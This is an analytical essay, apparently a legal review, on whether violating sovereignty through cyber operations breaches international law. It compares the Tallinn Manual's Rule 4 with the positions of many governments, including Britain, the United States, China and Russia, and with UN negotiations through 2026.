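Wheatley found only five protests in Schmitt and Vihul's survey in which states expressly invoked sovereignty against each other: over the Eichmann abduction, the Soviet satellite, a collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001, American drone strikes in Pakistan, and Russian military operations in Ukraine. Some of these also involved force. Lahmann argues that a state that complains of violated sovereignty may not have a separate rule in mind. When an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in 2020, Iraq called the attack an aggression and added that it violated Iraqi sovereignty. Lahmann reads the reference to sovereignty as a description of what the unlawful force had harmed.

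There was even less evidence of a sovereignty rule for cyber operations. Wheatley cites a 2018 study by Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, who examined attacks such as Shamoon, which destroyed the hard drives of tens of thousands of computers in Saudi Arabia. That damage is well above the level at which all the manual's experts would have found a violation. Yet no victim state in the cases they studied invoked a rule of sovereignty. Jack Goldsmith and Alex Loomis reached the same result in 2021.

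The silence counts against supporters of the rule, but not only against them. Governments that publicly blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack and Russia for NotPetya cited neither the rule nor any more specific rule derived from sovereignty. A government may have diplomatic reasons for leaving the law out of an accusation, or may not want to commit itself to a standard that its own agencies would have to meet. The absence of protests shows that states have not yet established a practice of enforcing the rule in cyberspace, but it is weaker evidence that they think no rule exists.

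### What does the tolerance of spying prove?

Corn and Taylor cite espionage to argue that a state can enter another's territory in secret without breaking international law. Spies risk only arrest, and their governments risk only a diplomatic quarrel.

Schmitt and Vihul think that spying could be either a customary exception to the duty to respect territory or unlawful conduct that is common. An exception would need its own opinio juris, and they find little. They quote the lawyer Quincy Wright, who wrote in 1962 that states spy with "a sense of wrong", not a sense of right. They add that if frequent breaches could disprove a rule, the bans on force and intervention would be in danger too. The 1992 edition of *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard treatise, also lists clandestine operations by a state's agents abroad among the acts the law forbids.

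The comparison with force is not entirely convincing. Governments that suffer an armed attack usually call it illegal under international law. Governments that catch a spy tend to expel or prosecute them under domestic law, which suggests that many do not regard the spying as an international wrong. But states rarely claim a right to spy on each other's territory, which they would do if they thought the law permitted it. The evidence is consistent with a rule that permits spying, but also with a prohibition that states rarely invoke because they all spy.

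Even if international law clearly permitted spying, the dispute over sabotage would remain. Corn and Taylor apply the same reasoning to operations against terrorists' servers, which goes too far. An agency can use the same access to copy a file or to wreck the machine, but the long practice they describe is one of gathering information, and it is no evidence that states also tolerate destruction.

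### Must lawyers prove the rule again for computers?

Both sides quote the same page of the Lotus judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided whether Turkey could prosecute a French officer after a collision at sea. Corn and Taylor cite the statement that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Schmitt and Vihul cite the Court's remark that the foremost restriction is that a state may not exercise its power in another's territory. Together, the statements support Schmitt and Vihul, because they make foreign territory the main exception to a state's freedom of action. But they leave open whether a person typing in one country exercises power in another.

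The argument about sea, air and space has a similar difficulty. Schmitt and Vihul answer that rights of passage at sea are exceptions to a coastal state's control over its waters, and that states needed a treaty to keep outer space free of territorial claims. Such exceptions make sense only if there is a general rule. This is persuasive for the sea, because the Court reasoned the same way about the Corfu Channel. But the argument also depends on how one views cyberspace. If it is a domain of its own, like outer space, states may still have to decide how sovereignty works there. If it is only a way of reaching machines on land, as Slovenia's government has said, the strict law of land territory already applies.

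Corn and Taylor accept that the old customary rule of non-intervention binds states in cyberspace, although they admit that hardly any practice shows how it applies there. If that rule can extend to cyberspace despite so little cyber practice, the lack of such practice is not enough to exclude sovereignty.

International courts do not extend old precedents freely, though. In the Lotus case the Court looked for precedents with "a close analogy" to the facts and refused to draw conclusions from incidents that involved only one ship. In 2012 the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Italian courts could hear claims over German wartime atrocities in Italy. It considered whether states lose their immunity for wrongs committed in the country whose courts are hearing the case, but only for acts by armed forces and those working with them in an armed conflict.

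By this standard, an unauthorised flight is a fairly close analogy for an officer who carries malware into a foreign data centre on a USB stick, but a more distant one for an operator who sends the same malware from home. Schmitt and Vihul partly concede this, since they consider the existence of the rule settled but say that practice and opinio juris will determine what it covers in cyberspace. Corn and Taylor leave the legality of operations below the threshold of intervention to the same process. The better view is that the general duty does not need to be proved again, but the claim that it covers remote damage still needs support from states.

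### Is "sovereignty" the right name for the rule?

Lahmann proposes a middle position. Sovereignty would remain a principle, as Britain says, but specific rules would follow from it beyond the bans on force and intervention. One would protect a state's territory from intrusion, and another would forbid a state to exercise its power on foreign soil. Lahmann finds this structure in older cases, such as the dispute over the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship that French agents sank in Auckland harbour. France and New Zealand agreed that the attack had violated New Zealand's territorial sovereignty. Lahmann treats territorial sovereignty as the rule and sovereignty in general as the interest behind it.

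The narrower name has a political purpose. Governments use the word sovereignty for many things, including control over what their citizens may read, and Lahmann fears that a broad rule would help authoritarian states defend censorship. Recent scholarship still uses the word just as broadly. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) finds that state practice confirms "digital sovereignty", but that some camps seek strict national control while others want an open internet. It also considers how territorial sovereignty could work in a medium without clear borders. Among other ideas, it explores a functional equivalent of the border, a doctrine that treats some places inside a country, such as international airports, as if they were the frontier.

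Lahmann admits that the alternative rules would protect states about as much as Rule 4 does, and Spector thinks it makes little difference whether lawyers speak of sovereignty or territorial integrity. Changing the name would not settle whether a foreign agency breaks the law by wiping a private company's servers.

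## Which governments depart from the Tallinn Manual, and how?

Most governments that have taken a view agree with the Tallinn Manual that violating another state's sovereignty is in itself a breach of international law (Kułaga 2024, *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*). Britain denies this, and France, Germany and Canada have expressly rejected its position (Terry 2024, *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*). When NATO's members reaffirmed in their 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations that sovereignty is a rule of international law, Britain added a reservation.

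Governments agree much less on what violates the rule. Some say that many of the milder operations that divided the manual's experts are violations, and a few say the same of any unauthorised entry. Others require more serious harm than the experts did. The United States and Israel have avoided committing to the rule.

If a foreign agency wiped a shipping firm's computers, and the firm lost a month's work but needed only new software, its case would be one of those that the Tallinn Manual's experts left open.

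### Is unauthorised entry enough?

Under the access-based view, a state violates sovereignty by any unauthorised entry into computer systems on another state's territory, even if it changes nothing there. The African Union took this view in January 2024, in a common position for its 55 member states. According to Kułaga, its members consider it always unlawful for a state to access infrastructure on foreign territory without authorisation, or to exercise law enforcement powers there through a network, even when this does no harm. Under this view, an agency that copied a foreign ministry's letters without disrupting the mail server would break international law, whereas a British official said in 2022 that it would not.

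Brazil reached much the same conclusion in 2021. It called sovereignty "a standalone rule" (as quoted by CCDCOE) and found no customary exceptions or thresholds specific to cyberspace. If the existing rule protects territory without requiring damage, and states haven't agreed on a different rule for computers, then an intrusion is unlawful even if it causes no damage. Brazil's example of a violation is the interception of telecommunications.

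France declared in 2019 that a breach of sovereignty includes "any cyberattack against French digital systems" and "any effects produced on French territory by digital means". Romania took a similar position in 2021. Both Kułaga and Terry interpret the French position as requiring no harm. But the French wording is a little less sweeping than the African Union's, because it refers to attacks and effects, not access. A spy who secretly copies a file produces no obvious effect in France, so whether the copying breaches sovereignty depends on how broadly the French government understands "cyberattack". France, like many other governments, also wants to assess operations case by case.

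Terry, a German law professor, thinks that the African Union is right because the ordinary rule does not require damage. An unauthorised flight, for example, violates sovereignty even if it harms nothing. When a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted over the United States in early 2023, State Department officials called it "a clear violation of our sovereignty" without claiming that it had done any harm. Like Schmitt and Vihul, Terry thinks that anyone who wants an exception for computers must prove that it exists, and considers this very difficult now that the African Union has opposed one. Terry also argues that a state exercises governmental power on foreign soil when it copies data from a server there, because local authorities would often need a court order to get the same data.

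The balloon is as weak a precedent for remote hacking as the older court rulings, because it was above American territory. The argument about court orders works well for police searching a foreign computer for evidence, but it is less convincing for espionage. Criminals also copy files without permission, so it is not obvious that a spy who does the same is exercising public authority.

The African Union's text represents more states than any other position on sovereignty. But it is a single document, and Kenya is the only African country among the 37 states that have published their own positions, going by Gronke and Steinbrecher's lists. Botswana, Malawi, Mauritius and Senegal have said they are preparing theirs. If those papers repeat the strict view, they will be better evidence than the African Union's text that individual African governments hold it and mean to apply it.

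Austria came close to adopting the access-based view in April 2024. According to Kułaga, Austria regards a limited intrusion as a violation only if it impairs the functioning of the state's infrastructure. Austria also extended the protection of sovereignty to government data that a state keeps in a data embassy, a server site in another country. An intruder could therefore violate a state's sovereignty by breaking into a machine outside its territory.

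Iran's 2020 statement is harder to classify. Terry groups Iran with France as governments that reject any requirement of harm, but Kułaga cites a passage in which Iran refers to the destabilisation of national security, which would be a demanding test if it applied to every operation.

### How much harm is enough?

Under the effects-based view, entering a foreign system is a violation only if the operation causes certain effects, such as damage or loss of functionality. Governments that hold this view disagree about how serious the effects must be and whether they need to be physical.

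In 2022, Canada gave one of the more precise accounts of when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. The operation must have significant harmful effects, such as forcing someone to repair or replace physical components. It falls below Canada's threshold if the victim only has to reboot a computer or reinstall its operating system. This question had divided the manual's experts, and Canada took the view that favours the state carrying out the operation. Under that test, the agency that wiped the shipping firm's computers would probably not have violated sovereignty, although the firm lost a month.

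Norway came to a different conclusion about a similar loss, saying in 2021 that a virus that encrypts data and makes them unusable for a substantial period would violate sovereignty, even if the machines are undamaged. Costa Rica took the position in 2023 that loss of functionality is enough, whoever owns the infrastructure, and that this includes the loss of an operating system's or database's functionality. The shipping firm's government would have a good claim under either position. Sweden also holds that interfering with data may violate sovereignty without physical harm, and Ireland does not rule this out.

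Slovenia counts temporary as well as permanent loss of functionality, but adds that the attacker must generally have intended the harm. If malicious code aimed at one country spreads further than planned and shuts down a company in another, the second country may suffer serious damage but find it hard to show a violation under Slovenia's definition.

Several governments have raised the threshold for a violation of sovereignty by excluding minor effects. Germany said in 2021 that physical effects and harm on another state's territory violate that state's sovereignty, but it excluded negligible physical effects and functional impairments "below a certain impact threshold". Denmark also disregards negligible effects. Poland requires "serious adverse effects", which may be physical or confined to cyberspace.

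The Czech Republic set an even higher bar in February 2024. One of the kinds of violation it listed requires a significant impact on national security, the economy, public health, public safety or the environment. As Kułaga notes, this is much more than a loss of functionality. A foreign agency's attack would be unlikely to meet the test if it wiped one private firm's office computers, but it might if it paralysed the country's main freight network.

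New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) accepts a stand-alone rule of territorial sovereignty, under which a state may not send troops, police or aircraft into another country without a recognised justification. The government is cautious about applying this rule unchanged to cyberspace because part of cyberspace is virtual and has no clear link to any territory, one operation may use machines in several countries at once, and an attacker can strike from a distance without warning. It concludes that a state violates sovereignty if it causes "significant harmful effects manifesting on the territory of another state".

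New Zealand considers that a state may take necessary measures on foreign machines against malicious hackers if the destructive effects are minimal. In each case, it would look at the scale and significance of the effects, the objective of the operation and the nature of the target. Because the objective matters, New Zealand could judge two operations with the same effects differently, for example if one agency deleted files to stop an attack and another deleted them to ruin a competitor.

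The thresholds address a common objection from defenders of the British view. As Kułaga summarises it, almost any interaction with a computer system changes something in it, so a rule without a threshold would multiply breaches of international law and put governments under pressure to react to each one. Requiring significant harm greatly reduces the number of breaches but makes the rule less precise, and defenders of the British view object to that too. Kułaga replies that non-intervention is no clearer, because the International Court of Justice did not define coercion short of force in the Nicaragua case.

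### Interference with the work of government

Several governments that otherwise require harm for a violation of sovereignty drop that requirement when an operation disrupts a governmental function, and on this point they mostly follow the manual. Norway says that interfering with data or services necessary for such functions is a violation whether or not anything was damaged. An attacker who held up social services or tax collection by blocking digital communication between public bodies and citizens would violate Norway's sovereignty even if every computer still worked.

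Canada lists health care, law enforcement, elections, tax collection, national defence and foreign relations, together with the services on which these depend. Including those services could extend the protection to private companies. For example, an attack on a contractor that runs a public hospital's computers may count, even though an equally damaging attack on a retailer would not.

The Czech position is less consistent here. In one paragraph, the government treats interference with governmental functions as a violation without requiring physical damage, but its list of examples refers to "significantly disrupting the exercise of those functions". A brief interruption of a tax website might count as a violation under the first wording but would be unlikely to under the second.

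### Accepting the rule without fixing its limits

Some governments are sure that the rule exists but less sure what it covers. The Netherlands, which counts interference with governmental functions as a violation, said in 2019 that the rule's precise boundaries were not yet fully settled. Switzerland found it particularly difficult to define a violation in cyberspace. Japan, Norway and Poland regarded a breach of sovereignty as easier to prove than a prohibited intervention, which implies a threshold below coercion but gives little indication of how far below.

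Finland gave the clearest reason for accepting the rule despite this uncertainty. It argued in 2020 that if hostile operations short of intervention could never be unlawful, they would remain unregulated and victims would lose an important opportunity to claim their rights. Someone who doubts that the rule exists could answer that a gap in the law does not prove there is a rule to fill it, but the argument does explain why a government with limited means of retaliation might want one.

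### The United States

The United States has avoided both accepting and denying the rule. Its officials have addressed the subject repeatedly since 2016, and their statements differ in small but legally important ways.

In November 2016, Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the State Department, said in a speech at the University of California, Berkeley, that a remote operation on computers in another state's territory is not unlawful merely because of where the computers are. He said this was clearest when the operation had no effects or only negligible ones. His position is incompatible with the access-based view, but not with a rule that prohibits serious damage. Terry even interprets the speeches of the Obama years to mean that violating sovereignty is unlawful.

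The US Defense Department moved closer to Britain's position in March 2020. In a speech to military lawyers, *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, its General Counsel, Ney, discussed cyber operations that the other state has not consented to and that amount to neither force nor prohibited intervention. He said the Department did not see enough widespread and consistent state practice, followed out of a sense of legal obligation, to conclude that customary law generally prohibits them.

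Ney argued that states do not share a view that all intrusions into foreign networks are prohibited, because many had stayed publicly silent about countless known ones. Like Corn and Taylor, he also relied on the long practice of espionage, so his lawyers might ask how closely a proposed operation resembles intelligence work.

Ney's office had already applied this view in its reviews. It supported the strategy of "defend forward", under which American forces disrupt hostile cyber activity at its source, often on foreign networks. If Ney had found a general prohibition, many of these operations would have needed a separate legal justification. He thought countermeasures would commonly be unavailable as a justification, because lawyers often cannot establish in time that the hostile activity was unlawful and that a particular state was responsible.

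Ney acknowledged that his view "shares similarities" with Wright's 2018 speech, but he did not repeat Wright's denial. He said that Department lawyers take sovereignty into account when they analyse an operation, and that there did not appear to be a rule under which "all infringements on sovereignty in cyberspace" are unlawful. Kułaga observes that this position is compatible with believing that some infringements are unlawful. The word "generally" in Ney's main finding also leaves that possibility open.

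In its 2021 submission to the UN expert group, included in the UN General Assembly compendium, the United States made this more explicit. It repeated that remote operations are not unlawful per se and added that the internet's design may lead to some encroachment on other jurisdictions. But it also said that an operation without the other state's consent "could also violate international law" in certain circumstances, even if it falls below the thresholds of force and intervention. Britain did not acknowledge this possibility in its submission to the same group. The United States did not explain which rule the unlawful operations would break. Sovereignty is the obvious candidate, but the United States said only that a state planning cyber activities needs to consider the equal sovereignty of others.

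Caroline Krass, a later General Counsel of the U.S. Department of Defense, used similar wording in 2023. Her *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* reaffirmed that states "must take into account" other states' sovereignty. She did not say whether a state that takes sovereignty into account and proceeds anyway can still break the law. Most of her discussion of international law concerned intervention and countermeasures.

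Krass was also more cautious than Britain about coercion. Britain and some others favour loss of control as the test. She warned that this test alone could make any disruptive operation that affects a state's protected affairs an unlawful intervention, even if the attacker had not meant to affect them. She left open whether loss of control is enough, and whether an attempt at coercion has to succeed.

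Britain recognises no breach below intervention but reads coercion broadly, while the United States allows for a lesser breach but describes non-intervention as a relatively narrow rule. The two may still agree about many serious attacks. A cyber operation that coercively prevented a state from protecting its population's health, for example, could be a prohibited intervention under both positions. The attack on the shipping firm, however, is probably lawful under the British position, while its status under the American position is unclear.

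### Israel and Australia

In 2020, Israel noted that states disagree about whether sovereignty is a principle or a binding rule, and it was not ready to accept that territorial sovereignty applies as a rule in cyberspace. It distinguished sovereignty as a concept from territorial sovereignty as a rule. It seems to doubt that the rule extends to computers, so it can still object to foreign aircraft or police on its territory.

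Kułaga also places Australia close to Britain, but the similarity is limited. In its 2021 submission, Australia described unlawful conduct mainly in terms of force and non-intervention, and used sovereignty to explain what a state owes others when harmful activity comes from its territory. It did not go nearly as far as Wright, who said that international law has no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber activity.

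### What everyone accepted at the United Nations

In the UN talks of 2021–2025, states debated whether sovereignty is a stand-alone, binding rule. Gronke and Steinbrecher name Austria, Brazil, Estonia, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Thailand and Viet Nam as examples of states that said it is, along with Nigeria, which spoke for the African Group. Other states did not want the reports from the talks to resolve the debate, and Israel was among those that urged caution.

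All members accepted a weaker text in the reports of 2024 and 2025, which affirm that "State sovereignty and the international norms and principles that flow from sovereignty" apply to states' use of information technology and to their jurisdiction over infrastructure on their territory. Members also agreed that conduct below the threshold of force may still be contrary to other principles, such as sovereignty or non-intervention.

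Supporters of the rule can cite the second passage, because it names sovereignty alongside non-intervention as something conduct may contravene. But both passages are compatible with the British view, because neither calls sovereignty a rule. The final report records that members expressed diverse views on the subject.

The European Union adopted a common declaration for its member states on 18 November 2024. According to Digital Watch's *EU Council affirms international law's role in cyberspace with new declaration*, it covers sovereignty, non-intervention, due diligence, attribution and countermeasures. A survey reported by ComplexDiscovery found that, as of early 2026, 17 NATO members had published their own statements, ten relied solely on the EU declaration, and Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had no position. The national positions of France, Germany and the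 Czech Republic still differ, and the declaration does not commit them to the same threshold.

### Positions from 2025 and 2026

Several governments published or revised positions shortly before the UN talks ended in July 2025. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* covers papers from Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea. New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) said in *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025) that the changes to its 2020 statement focused on collective countermeasures, due diligence and humanitarian law. The updated statement keeps the 2020 requirement of significant harmful effects.

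Belgium published its position later in 2025 and Slovenia followed in 2026, while Estonia has indicated that it will revise its position. More statements will not necessarily bring agreement on a threshold. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland spoke at the UN in July 2026 for 33 states, including France and Brazil as well as Germany, Canada and the Czech Republic. These governments hold quite different views of what violates sovereignty.

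The table gives the threshold for operations in general. Many of the governments that accept the rule also count interference with governmental functions as a violation, even if it causes no damage.

| Government | Date | View of sovereignty | Threshold for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (55 states) | 2024 | Rule | Any unauthorised access |
| Brazil | 2021 | Rule | No threshold; interception of telecommunications is enough |
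| France | 2019 | Rule | Any cyberattack on French systems or any effects on French territory |
| Austria | 2024 | Rule | Intrusion that impairs the functioning of infrastructure |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Rule | Damage or loss of functionality, including that of a database |
| Norway | 2021 | Rule | Includes making data unusable for a substantial period |
| Slovenia | 2026 | Rule | Intended damage, injury, or temporary or permanent loss of functionality |
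| Germany | 2021 | Rule | Physical effects or functional impairment above a minimum level |
| Poland | 2022 | Rule | Serious adverse effects, physical or digital |
| Canada | 2022 | Rule (territorial sovereignty only) | Significant harm, such as a need to repair or replace hardware |
| New Zealand | 2020, updated 2025 | Rule | Significant harmful effects, judged partly by objective and target |
| Czech Republic | 2024 | Rule | Includes disruption with a significant impact on security, the economy or public health |
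| Netherlands | 2019 | Rule | Interference with governmental functions; precise boundaries unsettled |
| Japan | 2021 | Rule | Easier to prove than intervention |
| United States | 2016–2023 | Neither accepted nor denied | Remote entry is not enough; some operations below intervention could be unlawful |
| Israel | 2020 | Not ready to accept the rule for cyberspace | None stated |

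## What do China and Russia say?

China's published view of sovereignty in cyberspace is one of the strictest of any government. China says that a state may not enter another state's computer systems without permission or use computers to spy on it. Russia has said far less about which intrusions are unlawful. Its diplomats have concentrated on a new treaty and on stopping other governments from making accusations without publishing evidence. The two governments support each other at the UN, but their legal texts have less in common than that support suggests.

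### China's two papers of 2021

China published two papers in late 2021, which CCDCOE treats together as China's national position in *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* (2021). In the first, *China's Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (2021), published in October, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that sovereignty gives a state jurisdiction over the infrastructure, data and online activities on its territory. It added that states should oppose activities that impair another state's critical infrastructure or steal important data from it, and should not obtain data stored abroad through companies without the other state's permission. The ministry used the word "should" for nearly all of this and presented it as norms to develop at the UN, so it is hard to tell how much of it the ministry already considered law.

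In December, China was more definite. *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* calls sovereignty "a legally binding principle under international law" and defines it as a state's "internal supremacy and external independence" over the computer infrastructure, activities and data within its territory. Much of the paper concerns what a government may do at home, including choosing its own model of internet governance, restricting online content that harms the public interest, and prohibiting foreign organisations from spreading fabricated information that seriously damages national security. Lahmann feared that a broad rule of sovereignty would help governments defend censorship in this way.

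China holds that no state may access another's infrastructure without permission or engage in computer-enabled espionage, including mass surveillance and the theft of important data and personal information. Its view is therefore access-based, like the African Union's, and it is unusually explicit about spying.

One sentence in China's position is ambiguous about whether an intrusion must cause damage to violate sovereignty. China wrote that violating sovereignty "will constitute a wrongful act", and gave as examples "unauthorized penetration into the network systems" of another state, "causing disruption or damage" to infrastructure, or undermining a state's exclusive sovereign rights. In the English text, these could be three separate wrongs, or penetration could be wrongful only if it causes damage. The first reading fits better with the flat ban on access without permission. But a lawyer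 defending a harmless intrusion could use the second, and China added that particular circumstances "may require certain contextualization". The agency that wiped the shipping firm's computers would have violated sovereignty on either reading.

China's account of non-intervention is also broad. It forbids intervention in other states' "rights to survival, security and development in cyberspace" and does not mention coercion, the element Britain and the United States have focused on most.

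### Critical infrastructure and AI in the 2026 paper

China submitted a third paper to the UN's Global Mechanism in July 2026. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) declares that no country "shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means". It singles out infrastructure that affects people's wellbeing and public interests in "such areas as" energy, transport, water, finance, public services, e-government, and defence science, technology and industry.

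The list does not name data centres or AI, although the ministry discussed AI at length elsewhere in the paper. The words "such areas as" show that the list is not exhaustive, and some of its entries are broad. There would be a good case for counting a military laboratory that trains models for weapons as part of defence science. The case would be weaker for a company that trains a commercial chatbot, unless perhaps it also worked for the armed forces. The power station that supplies the company's data centre would be covered as energy infrastructure, whether or not the data centre itself was.

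Braverman's four sectors overlap with this list in energy and finance, but she treated an operation against them as unlawful only if it was coercive, a condition China did not attach. But Braverman was describing what she took to be existing law, while the Chinese ministry called its points "propositions" and did not say whether the ban already binds states. The ministry also did not define sabotage, though copying files would not normally count.

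In the paper, the ministry also asked countries to respect each other's "digital sovereignty". It said every country has a right to choose its own path of AI development and its own AI technologies, products and services, and that no country should have to take sides. Xin Yanyan, of a research centre at Fudan University, interpreted this as a right to independent research and development. As quoted in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), Xin saw its practical value in removing "small yard, high fence" barriers. American officials have used that phrase for strict export controls on a limited range of advanced technologies.

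Digital sovereignty therefore seems to be aimed mainly at export controls and at pressure on third countries not to buy Chinese products. If a foreign agency wrecked a government's AI project, that government could still use the same wording to argue that the agency had overridden a choice that belonged to the state, much as Visger argued about attacks on a country's electricity supply. China does not make that argument in the paper, which never connects the right to choose an AI path with the ban on sabotage.

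### What Russia has committed itself to

Russia's main legal text is its 2021 submission to the UN expert group, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of the Russian Federation (2021)* (2021). Russia accepted that the principles of the UN Charter, including sovereign equality, non-interference and the inviolability of borders, apply to what it calls "information space". But it wrote that, because people can act there anonymously, states should not apply international law automatically or by "simple extrapolation" and should first agree at the UN on how particular rules work.

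The submission does not settle whether an unauthorised entry violates sovereignty, or whether wiping a private firm's computers does. A Russian lawyer could cite the inviolability of borders to argue for a strict rule, or cite the warning about extrapolation, which resembles Wright's wording in 2018, to argue against one.

Russia was more specific about what happens after an incident. It accepted that a state is responsible for its own institutions and for people acting under its control, and that an injured state can take countermeasures, provided they do not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. It wanted to make it a binding duty for states to substantiate their accusations, which had been a recommendation since 2015.

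Russia's proposed treaty exists only in outline. The Council on Foreign Relations dates the nine-page concept to 7 March 2023. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria sent it to the UN Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 15 May 2023* (2023). Under the Russian Federation's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, states would not use force against each other's information infrastructure, use information technology to undermine another state's sovereignty, or intentionally damage critical infrastructure. The concept cites voluntary UN norms for several of these provisions, so the main change would be to make those norms binding.

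The concept also lists using another state's "information resources" without its approval as a threat, but the proposed rules don't mention it. Russia has therefore come close to the access-based view but has not adopted it.

The proposal is much wider than a treaty about hacking because it covers "information". The listed threats include spreading material harmful to a country's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment", and states would have to abstain from "hostile propaganda" intended to interfere in another's affairs. Other clauses oppose technological monopolies and unilateral sanctions that restrict access to technology. The concept does not define an attack on sovereignty or set a threshold of damage, and it leaves the details of verification to later negotiations.

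### The argument for a treaty

The *Statement by the Russian Delegation at the Seventh Session* (2024), from Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, explains why Russia considers existing law insufficient. Russia argues that information technology crosses borders, conceals its users, may contain hidden functions, and serves both civilian and military purposes. It also argues that states have agreed only that certain broad principles apply, but not on how to apply them. Russia concludes that international law has many "gaps" here and that only new norms, preferably in a universal treaty, can fill them.

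In July 2026 Russia's delegation told the Global Mechanism that voluntary rules cannot guarantee compliance or remove differences of interpretation, according to the UN transcript. China called the Russian concept "a very good basis" for discussion. Iran argued that states would not have needed the recent UN Convention against Cybercrime if existing law had been enough. Russia, which initiated that convention, cited the 78 signatures on it as evidence of demand.

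One problem is that governments disagree about what the rules require. They do not agree, for example, on whether the attack on the shipping firm was unlawful. A treaty could settle this, but the Russian concept would not, because it forbids undermining sovereignty without explaining which intrusions do so. Governments that now disagree about what sovereignty means could all sign it without resolving that disagreement.

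The other problem is that victims often cannot prove who attacked them. New rules alone would not supply that evidence, so a treaty would help only if it gave someone the power to investigate. The cybercrime convention is a weak precedent for solving either problem, because it mainly concerns how states prosecute private offenders and help each other's police.

Western governments answer that the law already exists and needs applying. Ireland said it saw no significant gaps in the law itself, as distinct from gaps in states' shared understanding of it. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) lists further objections to a new treaty: technology changes too fast for treaty negotiations, the text could restrict free expression, it might cast doubt on older treaties such as the Geneva Conventions, and Russia and China are expected to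 ignore it. France similarly regretted at the July session that the treaty's keenest defenders were trampling on existing law.

These governments may be right that Russia would not comply with a new treaty, but they also accuse Russia of breaking the existing law, so this is not a good reason to prefer the existing law. The objection about vagueness is stronger. A treaty that prohibited hostile propaganda and undermining sovereignty would give governments new grounds for complaint without specifying what an intelligence agency had to stop doing.

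Some small countries have a more practical objection. Kiribati, which had sent three people to New York, said it had spent three years on the cybercrime negotiations and its networks were "not one day better defended" afterwards. It did not oppose a treaty in principle, but first wanted help understanding the present law. The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank in Moscow, has itself called universal binding rules "an elusive task" for the foreseeable future, and blames Western opposition.

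Russia prefers treaties partly because of its legal tradition. In *There and Back Again?*, Lumiste (2023) explains that Russian doctrine puts treaties above custom because states consent to them explicitly. The Russian constitution gives treaties priority over domestic statutes but does not explicitly give customary law the same priority. Lumiste also thinks that Russia wants to limit its adversaries' capabilities, which is compatible with a sincere preference for treaties.

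### Self-defence and the law of war

In an October 2021 paper, China asks states to handle both the law on resorting to force and the law of armed conflict "with prudence", to avoid turning cyberspace into a battlefield. If a cyber operation can be an armed attack, a state that says it has suffered one may claim a right to respond with missiles. That state may be wrong about who attacked it or may be looking for an excuse to use force, and only militarily strong states can make much use of the right. Cuba expressed this fear most directly in July 2026, when it denied that a cyber operation can amount to an armed attack.

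China's present papers do not go as far as Cuba does, but Chinese diplomats once took a similar position, according to Ku's 2017 essay *How China's Views on the Law of Jus ad Bellum*. Ku attributes that position to a strict reading of the UN Charter, under which states may use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. But Ku also cites a 2014 report to a US congressional commission, which suggested that China might be withholding its definition of an act of war to preserve "strategic flexibility". One Chinese commentator, however, called preventive self-defence in cyberspace necessary in a China Daily opinion article and wanted states to recognise it as legitimate.

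On wartime law, China told the July meeting that civilians and combatants are already hard to tell apart in cyber conflicts, and that the involvement of large technology companies makes this harder. Russia holds that states cannot simply extend wartime law to cyberspace, but Lumiste notes that Russia's own treaty proposals contain little about that law.

The *EU Statement* (2026) replies that applying humanitarian law neither encourages the militarisation of cyberspace nor legitimises cyber warfare. Brazil, which is not part of the Western camp, said that if recognising these rules endorsed cyber warfare, humanitarian law itself would endorse the use of force in general. This argument is convincing for humanitarian law, because those rules protect civilians regardless of who started the war or why. It does not answer the objection about self-defence, because Article 51 does permit force.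 Anyone who wants to reassure Cuba has to show that the threshold for an armed attack is high and that states will respect it.

### Accusations and evidence

Russia's concept would prohibit "unsubstantiated accusations", particularly those intended to justify sanctions. It would also bar a state from blaming another merely because an attack came through computers on the other's territory. The second rule is sensible because attackers often use hijacked machines abroad, and the UN expert groups have endorsed similar language.

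The demand for proof also has support beyond Russia's allies. Indonesia told the July meeting that attribution should be objective and transparent, and must never be used as a political tool. A country without a large intelligence service cannot check an American or British accusation, yet may have to decide whether to join sanctions based on it.

Western governments reply that publishing the evidence can expose how they obtained it. Wright said in 2018 that a state has no legal obligation to disclose the information behind an accusation. Pavlova and colleagues think that Russia's proposal would set an unrealistically high standard for accusations, which would let states hide their operations. Both sides have a point, and an impartial body that could examine secret evidence would partly satisfy them. Cuba complained in July that no such body exists. The Russian concept provides for verifying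 compliance under UN auspices, but does not say who would examine the evidence for an accusation or how.

### Who may make the rules

None of these Chinese and Russian texts names the Tallinn Manual, but both states object to the way such documents are produced. In its 2026 paper, China warns against "small-circle governance". According to EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber diplomacy project, Chinese delegates have told other states to seek a universal consensus on how the law applies instead of offering "self-explanations" regionally or in small groups. Under Russian legal doctrine, as Lumiste describes it, private organisations and individuals cannot make international law.

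Both complaints are easy to make against the manual, because its authors were independent and its host is accredited by NATO. Its first edition also dealt with cyber warfare, the subject on which China and Russia most want caution. But China can hardly object that the manual limits states too much in peacetime, since China's own position accepts the substance of Rule 4 and also prohibits much conduct that the manual's experts allowed or could not agree on.

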